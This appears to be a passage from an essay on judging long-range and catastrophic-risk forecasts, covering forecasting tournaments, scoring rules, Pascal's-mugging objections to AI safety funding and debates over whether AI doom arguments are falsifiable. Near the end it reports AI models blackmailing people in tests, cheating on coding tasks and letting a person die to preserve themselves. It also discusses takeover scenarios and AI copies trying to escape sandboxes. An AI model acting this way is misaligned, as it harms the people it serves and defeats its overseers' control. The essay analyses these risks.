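By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, as the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results were:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
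| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

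The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. That rule does well when most questions concern slow trends or unlikely events that don't happen, but it would miss any catastrophe.

The institute also compared people's short-term accuracy with their views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so they gave no reason to prefer either the 6% or the 1%. A real connection could still exist. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and only 38 of the institute's questions had answers.

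The AI questions are weaker evidence than they look. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and multiply its four probabilities, the experts gave the actual results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But one surprise, that AI was improving faster than people expected, could explain all four results, so they don't count as four independent tests. They are also evidence about how fast AI is improving, not about whether fast progress leads to extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, so near-term results can do little to settle the disagreement about AI risk.

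An earlier experiment suggests that some forecasters learn from such surprises. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions about AI tests from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

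### Forecasts made decades ahead

A better test of long-range forecasting would be to check whether old forecasts came true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that this is surprisingly hard. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, and nobody had recorded a simple method's predictions for comparison.

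*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of these problems by scoring numerical forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within five, ten and 25 years. On the nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better average Brier score than everyone else (0.034 against 0.057) and also beat a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change. They did no better than the others on the border questions.

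So some people can predict some things 25 years ahead. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. It also can't show who is good at judging very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10% and round anything below 5% to zero, so someone who believed in a one in 50 chance could give the same answer as someone who believed in one in a million. About 65% of all answers were zero.

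In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists put it at 11% and the others at 18%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this will happen whenever experts take a risk less seriously than other people do and the disaster then occurs. Until it occurs, the people who take the risk less seriously will have the better record.

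For such events, the researchers recommend the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a disaster occurs after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a strong reason not to understate the risk of a limited nuclear war, though it can't score a forecast of extinction.

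Trusting the century-long forecasts of people who did well over 25 years would make little difference here, because the specialists put the chance of nuclear war by 2097 at 40% and the others at 42%.

### What a failed prediction should cost

If the diplomat's channel can work only when both governments install it, a refusal by either one ends the project. Most failed predictions are less decisive. Suppose she predicts that leaders will use the channel in an exercise, which she thinks is 80% likely if it would one day prevent a war and 40% likely if it wouldn't. If the leaders ignore it, that result was 20% likely in the first case and 60% likely in the second, so her estimate of the chance that the channel would prevent a war should fall by a factor of about three, from one in 10,000 to one in 30,000.

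If the war would have killed 300 million people, the channel still saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and she may reasonably continue. But after ten independent failures of this kind, her estimate would be about one in 590 million, and the channel would save only half a life in expectation.

Her supporters might say after each failure that the exercise was unrealistic. Tetlock and colleagues describe the same habit on both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how defenders of a research programme protect its central beliefs by adjusting other assumptions. Believers in forecasting can blame a bad result on poor training or a small sample, and sceptics can call a good one a fluke. To prevent this, the researchers propose that opponents agree in advance how much each possible result should change their minds, and keep public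 scorecards of who honours the agreement.

The diplomat can do the same before each exercise. Her 20% chance of failure should already include the possibility that the exercise is unrealistic. She can later blame a failure on an unrealistic exercise only to the extent that she has independent evidence for this, such as a fault in the equipment that day.

She should also avoid predictions that would probably come true even if the project were going to fail. Suppose leaders were 95% likely to attend the opening ceremony for a channel that would prevent a war, and 90% likely to attend one for a channel that wouldn't. Their attendance should raise her estimate of the project's chance of success by only about 6%, and even ten such results in a row would not double it.

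## Claims about transformative AI as a test case

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some researchers expect it to cause a catastrophe unless people act soon, and critics often call this warning a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen compares a prominent version of the warning to a plea from someone who claims to be an alien in need of help. If people always paid, con artists would end up with nearly everything the planet produces, so Cohen would ask for evidence that the speaker is an alien.

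A donor who hears a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe should ask how likely the catastrophe is and how much her money would change that likelihood. People often answer the charge that such warnings are a Pascal's mugging by addressing only the first question.

### A high risk and a small difference

Many informed people think an AI catastrophe is more than a remote possibility. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that, in his personal view, AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year figure, which assumes that AI companies fail to take proactive steps. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by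 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than the probability Pascal gives his mugger's claim.

Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high risk doesn't rule out a mugging. Imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still doubt that giving him your wallet will affect how the coin lands.

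Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and $10 billion of safety research would lower this to 9%. If every dollar lowers the risk by the same amount, a $3,500 donation saves 28 lives in expectation. This calculation, unlike Tarsney's, doesn't need to count future generations. But if the same research lowers the risk by only one in 100,000, the donation saves about 0.03 lives in expectation, and the donor should give to the health programme that saves one. The answer is the same whether the risk starts at 10% or 50%.

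Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough, partly because most readers are connected to a president or the head of an AI company through only a few acquaintances. One commenter replied that the argument is usually about what society should do, not what one person should do. A government that could lower the risk by a percentage point would not be making a Pascalian bet on a tiny probability.

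Another commenter pointed out that small contributions can add up. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, and they have good reason to want the whole group to do the work. This reply fails if all 10,000 rely on the same mistaken idea, just as paying a million muggers is pointless if none of them has magic.

### Where the comparison with voting fails

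According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging, the case for AI safety work is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* reports that some early work put the chance of casting the decisive vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In an election with 10 million voters, that is between one in 10 million and one in a million. If the better party would do $1 billion more good, a vote has an expected value to society of between $100 and $1,000, and few people would call voting for that reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

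The comparison shows that a tiny chance of making a difference isn't always a reason to do nothing. But a voter can estimate that chance from polls and past elections, and a vote for a candidate can't reduce that candidate's total. The AI donor has no comparable records, and her money may do harm. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems using people's judgements of their answers. Such methods make AI easier to control, but they also make it more useful, which can attract money and speed up development.

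A commenter under the same post suggested that even much smaller probabilities aren't Pascalian if evidence supports them well. For example, the chance of a "planet killer" asteroid striking Earth is around one in a million to one in 10 million per century, and astronomers can calculate it because they have observed thousands of smaller impacts. Most estimates for AI are far higher but are supported by much less evidence.

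### The charge of unfalsifiability

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nothing could count against this theory before the disaster. The three of them founded Mechanize, a company that helps to build AI capable of doing people's jobs, and they begin by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their interest in the answer is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. The charge goes as follows:

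1. The theory is about current training methods, so current AI should provide evidence for it. The book relies mostly on parables and fiction.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares predict "alien" goals, but the bad behaviour they cite is rare and looks human. Hitler, for example, was a real person, so an antisemitic chatbot is not acting like an alien.
3. They treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly.
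4. They did not foresee today's language models, and after each surprise they have said that their theory was compatible with it.
5. They say that developers will get only one try with a superintelligence, so success with weaker systems can't reassure anyone.

As with the photographs of the rumoured missile base, the lack of evidence in the book counts against its thesis only to the extent that we would expect more by now if the thesis were true. Suppose someone considers three hypotheses and then observes years of mostly friendly behaviour by AI:

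| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of mostly friendly behaviour | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training creates dangerous goals that show early | 20% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Training creates dangerous goals that show only when AI could win | 10% | 90% | 12.3% |
| Training creates roughly the intended goals | 70% | 90% | 86.3% |

The total credence in dangerous goals falls from 30% to about 14%, so friendly behaviour should reassure this person a good deal. But they can't use it to judge whether the 10% for hidden goals was reasonable. Barnett and colleagues compare such suspicions to thinking that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone. We dismiss that idea because we know a great deal about people who bake cookies. We know much less about what a system more capable than any human would do, so the comparison doesn't justify giving hidden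 goals an equally low prior.

A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that logical arguments count too, since some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. Such arguments still have to be good. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but gave them a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think AI training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will probably come to condemn it too.

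That is a serious objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that training will always work. The goals can also be dangerous without being alien. Another reader pointed out that one human with ordinary selfish preferences might cause a disaster if they became superintelligent.

The objection that the theory explains everything after the fact is harder to answer. A theory that fits friendly and unfriendly chatbots equally well has the same weakness as Adler's. Its supporters could respond by stating now what they expect from the next few generations of AI.

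On the claim that developers get only a single try, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues compare future AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. If AI spends years at that level, developers can find problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be like testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. But engineers learn something from tests on Earth, and if a safety method began to fail as AI grew more capable, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory before any catastrophe.

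### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI, though not to people making them. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a well-supported model, or having a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

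Nothing similar to an AI takeover has happened. People have compared it to animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but these comparisons are little help in judging whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligence. There is also no accepted model for estimating the risk, as there is for asteroids. A forecaster's good track record doesn't help because it can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks.

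Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this last point with two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it takes around 100 million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster will have the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. If both answer the same questions, around 100,000 are enough, because their scores then differ only on events with a probability below 1%. That is still far more than any tournament asks.

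They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters who call an event impossible receive an unlimited penalty if the event then happens, which may push unsure forecasters toward the top of their range. This incentive disappears for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

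They conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, such as restricting AI development, and choose ones that help even if the risk is negligible. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a later essay by the pair on the downsides of extraordinary measures.

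One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that uncertainty applies to their position too. Their claim that restricting development would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader wanted policies that would also help if the risk turned out to be high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

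A government that lets development continue is also relying on a judgement of the risk, even if it never states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a good rule when people mainly endanger themselves, but it is less clearly right when a company may endanger people who never agreed to the risk, because permission, like restriction, then makes others bear the consequences of a disputed belief.

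The disagreement is partly about what people should do while unsure. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities but make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support both policies but might not think they are enough.

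### What 2025 and 2026 have tested

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people describe the stakes in detail but never say precisely what the hazard is. He defines risk as the hazard's probability, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. "AI" is too vague to be a hazard. Splitting the story into separate claims makes it more precise, and shows that people have tested some of them:

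| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match experts at very hard intellectual work | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, in mathematics |
| Training can produce behaviour that developers don't want | Blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks | Yes |
| AI will speed up AI research | METR's estimate for Anthropic | Yes, at one company |
| The speed-up will feed on itself and produce superintelligence | Forecasts and early trends | Not yet |
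| A superintelligence would seize power and succeed | Arguments and stories | No |

The evidence on capability is now very strong. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that in November 2026 volunteer mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. A year earlier, Kraus had noted that Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, could prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training. In the story, Sable then steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

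Real AI has matched Sable's mathematics without doing the other things Sable does in the story. That is some evidence against the story, but only a little against the theory, which doesn't imply that every AI able to prove the hypothesis could also defeat humanity. Anyone who dismissed the whole scenario because they thought AI would never be that capable has more to reconsider.

Developers and users have also documented unwanted behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares cite examples including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed. These cases refute the claim that AI only does what its developers intend. But an artificial test can't show how often such things would happen in ordinary use, and cheating at coding is very different from plotting a takeover.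 Christiano expects better ways of grading AI's work to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) said the idea had gone sixty years without empirical validation. The independent evaluator METR has since tested part of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully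 check the estimate.

An explosion would take more than one doubling of the pace. Each improvement would have to make the next one come sooner, many times over, without a shortage of computing power or data stopping the process. Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on unfalsifiability and now works at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil put the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

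Forecasters can learn something from whether an explosion happens. If you find 15% and 55% equally credible and no explosion happens, your credence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 35%. If one does happen, it should rise to about 79%. Kokotajlo and Erdil have also made predictions that can help show who was closer without waiting for a disaster. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil expects full automation of work around 2040, but predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed.

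None of these results would test whether a superintelligence would try to take over and succeed, which could be fully tested only by letting one try. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Other AI systems could monitor a superintelligence, laboratories could tighten their security, and inventing new weapons might take a long time even for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would find strategies nobody can anticipate.

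Much of the disagreement about the total risk comes from this step. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his 10% risk of a takeover in that time implies that superintelligence, if built, has around a 30% chance of leading to one. Someone who agrees about superintelligence but puts that second chance at one in 10,000 gets a total risk of one in 30,000. We can't tell which of them is right from progress in mathematics or programming.

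### Promises of vast benefit

Hopes for AI can be as hard to test as fears. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that human extinction isn't coming, that everyone telling that story is selling something, and that AI is bringing "the most magical age in human history". But companies building AI also have something to sell. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* says the logic is the same if the beggar offers to bring about a utopia instead of preventing a catastrophe. One of Thornley's commenters imagined a stranger asking the head of Microsoft for $140 billion to create God, promising that the executive could then be God's boss.

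Not every hope for AI is a Pascal's mugging, because some large benefits are quite likely. But a high chance that AI will eventually cure many diseases is not enough to justify building it faster, just as a high chance of catastrophe is not enough to justify a donation to prevent it. The case for building AI faster depends on how much sooner the cures would arrive and how hurrying would affect the risk.

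Suppose AI will eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year. A project that brought this forward by one day would save about 82,000 lives. If hurrying also raised the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by more than about one in 100,000, the expected deaths would outnumber the lives saved. Bringing the benefit forward by a year would justify an added risk of up to about 0.4%. Counting future generations makes extinction far worse but adds little to the harm of a day's delay, unless the delay makes extinction more likely. The small change in risk is again the hardest figure to estimate.

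The Riemann proof makes it more believable that AI will make scientific discoveries, but it doesn't show that everyone will share the benefits or that people will stay in control. A prediction that AI will cure a named disease by 2030 can fail, but nobody can disprove a promise of a magical age that has no date or definition, and its supporters can always say that reaching that age takes more computing power. When a cure arrives, patients will see that it works, but they won't know whether a particular company's hurry brought it forward by a year, a day or not at all.

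### Why prevention would leave no proof

If superintelligence arrives and nothing terrible happens, people who worked on safety will say their precautions helped, and people who thought AI was safe will say there was never any danger. Both groups predicted survival, though the first did so only if the precautions were good enough. If governments stop anyone from building superintelligence, nobody will find out what it would have done.

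Some kinds of prevention can be verified. If a spacecraft pushed a large asteroid off course, astronomers could calculate where the asteroid would have struck. Climate scientists can at least compare emissions with a forecast that assumes no effort to reduce them. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers argued that AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so nobody can clearly separate what safety researchers contributed from what ordinary product development would have achieved.

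Many people would also share any success. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares good safety work to aviation, where a hero's last-minute rescue means the system has already failed. A person can spend a worthwhile career making accidents slightly less likely without ever having "much of a highlight reel".

Engineers can get one kind of evidence about AI that the diplomat can't get about her channel. She can't rerun a crisis without it, but they can run copies of the same AI in a sealed test environment, with and without a safeguard. If only the unguarded copies keep trying to escape, the engineers know that the safeguard changed the AI's behaviour there, but not whether an escape in the real world would have killed anyone.
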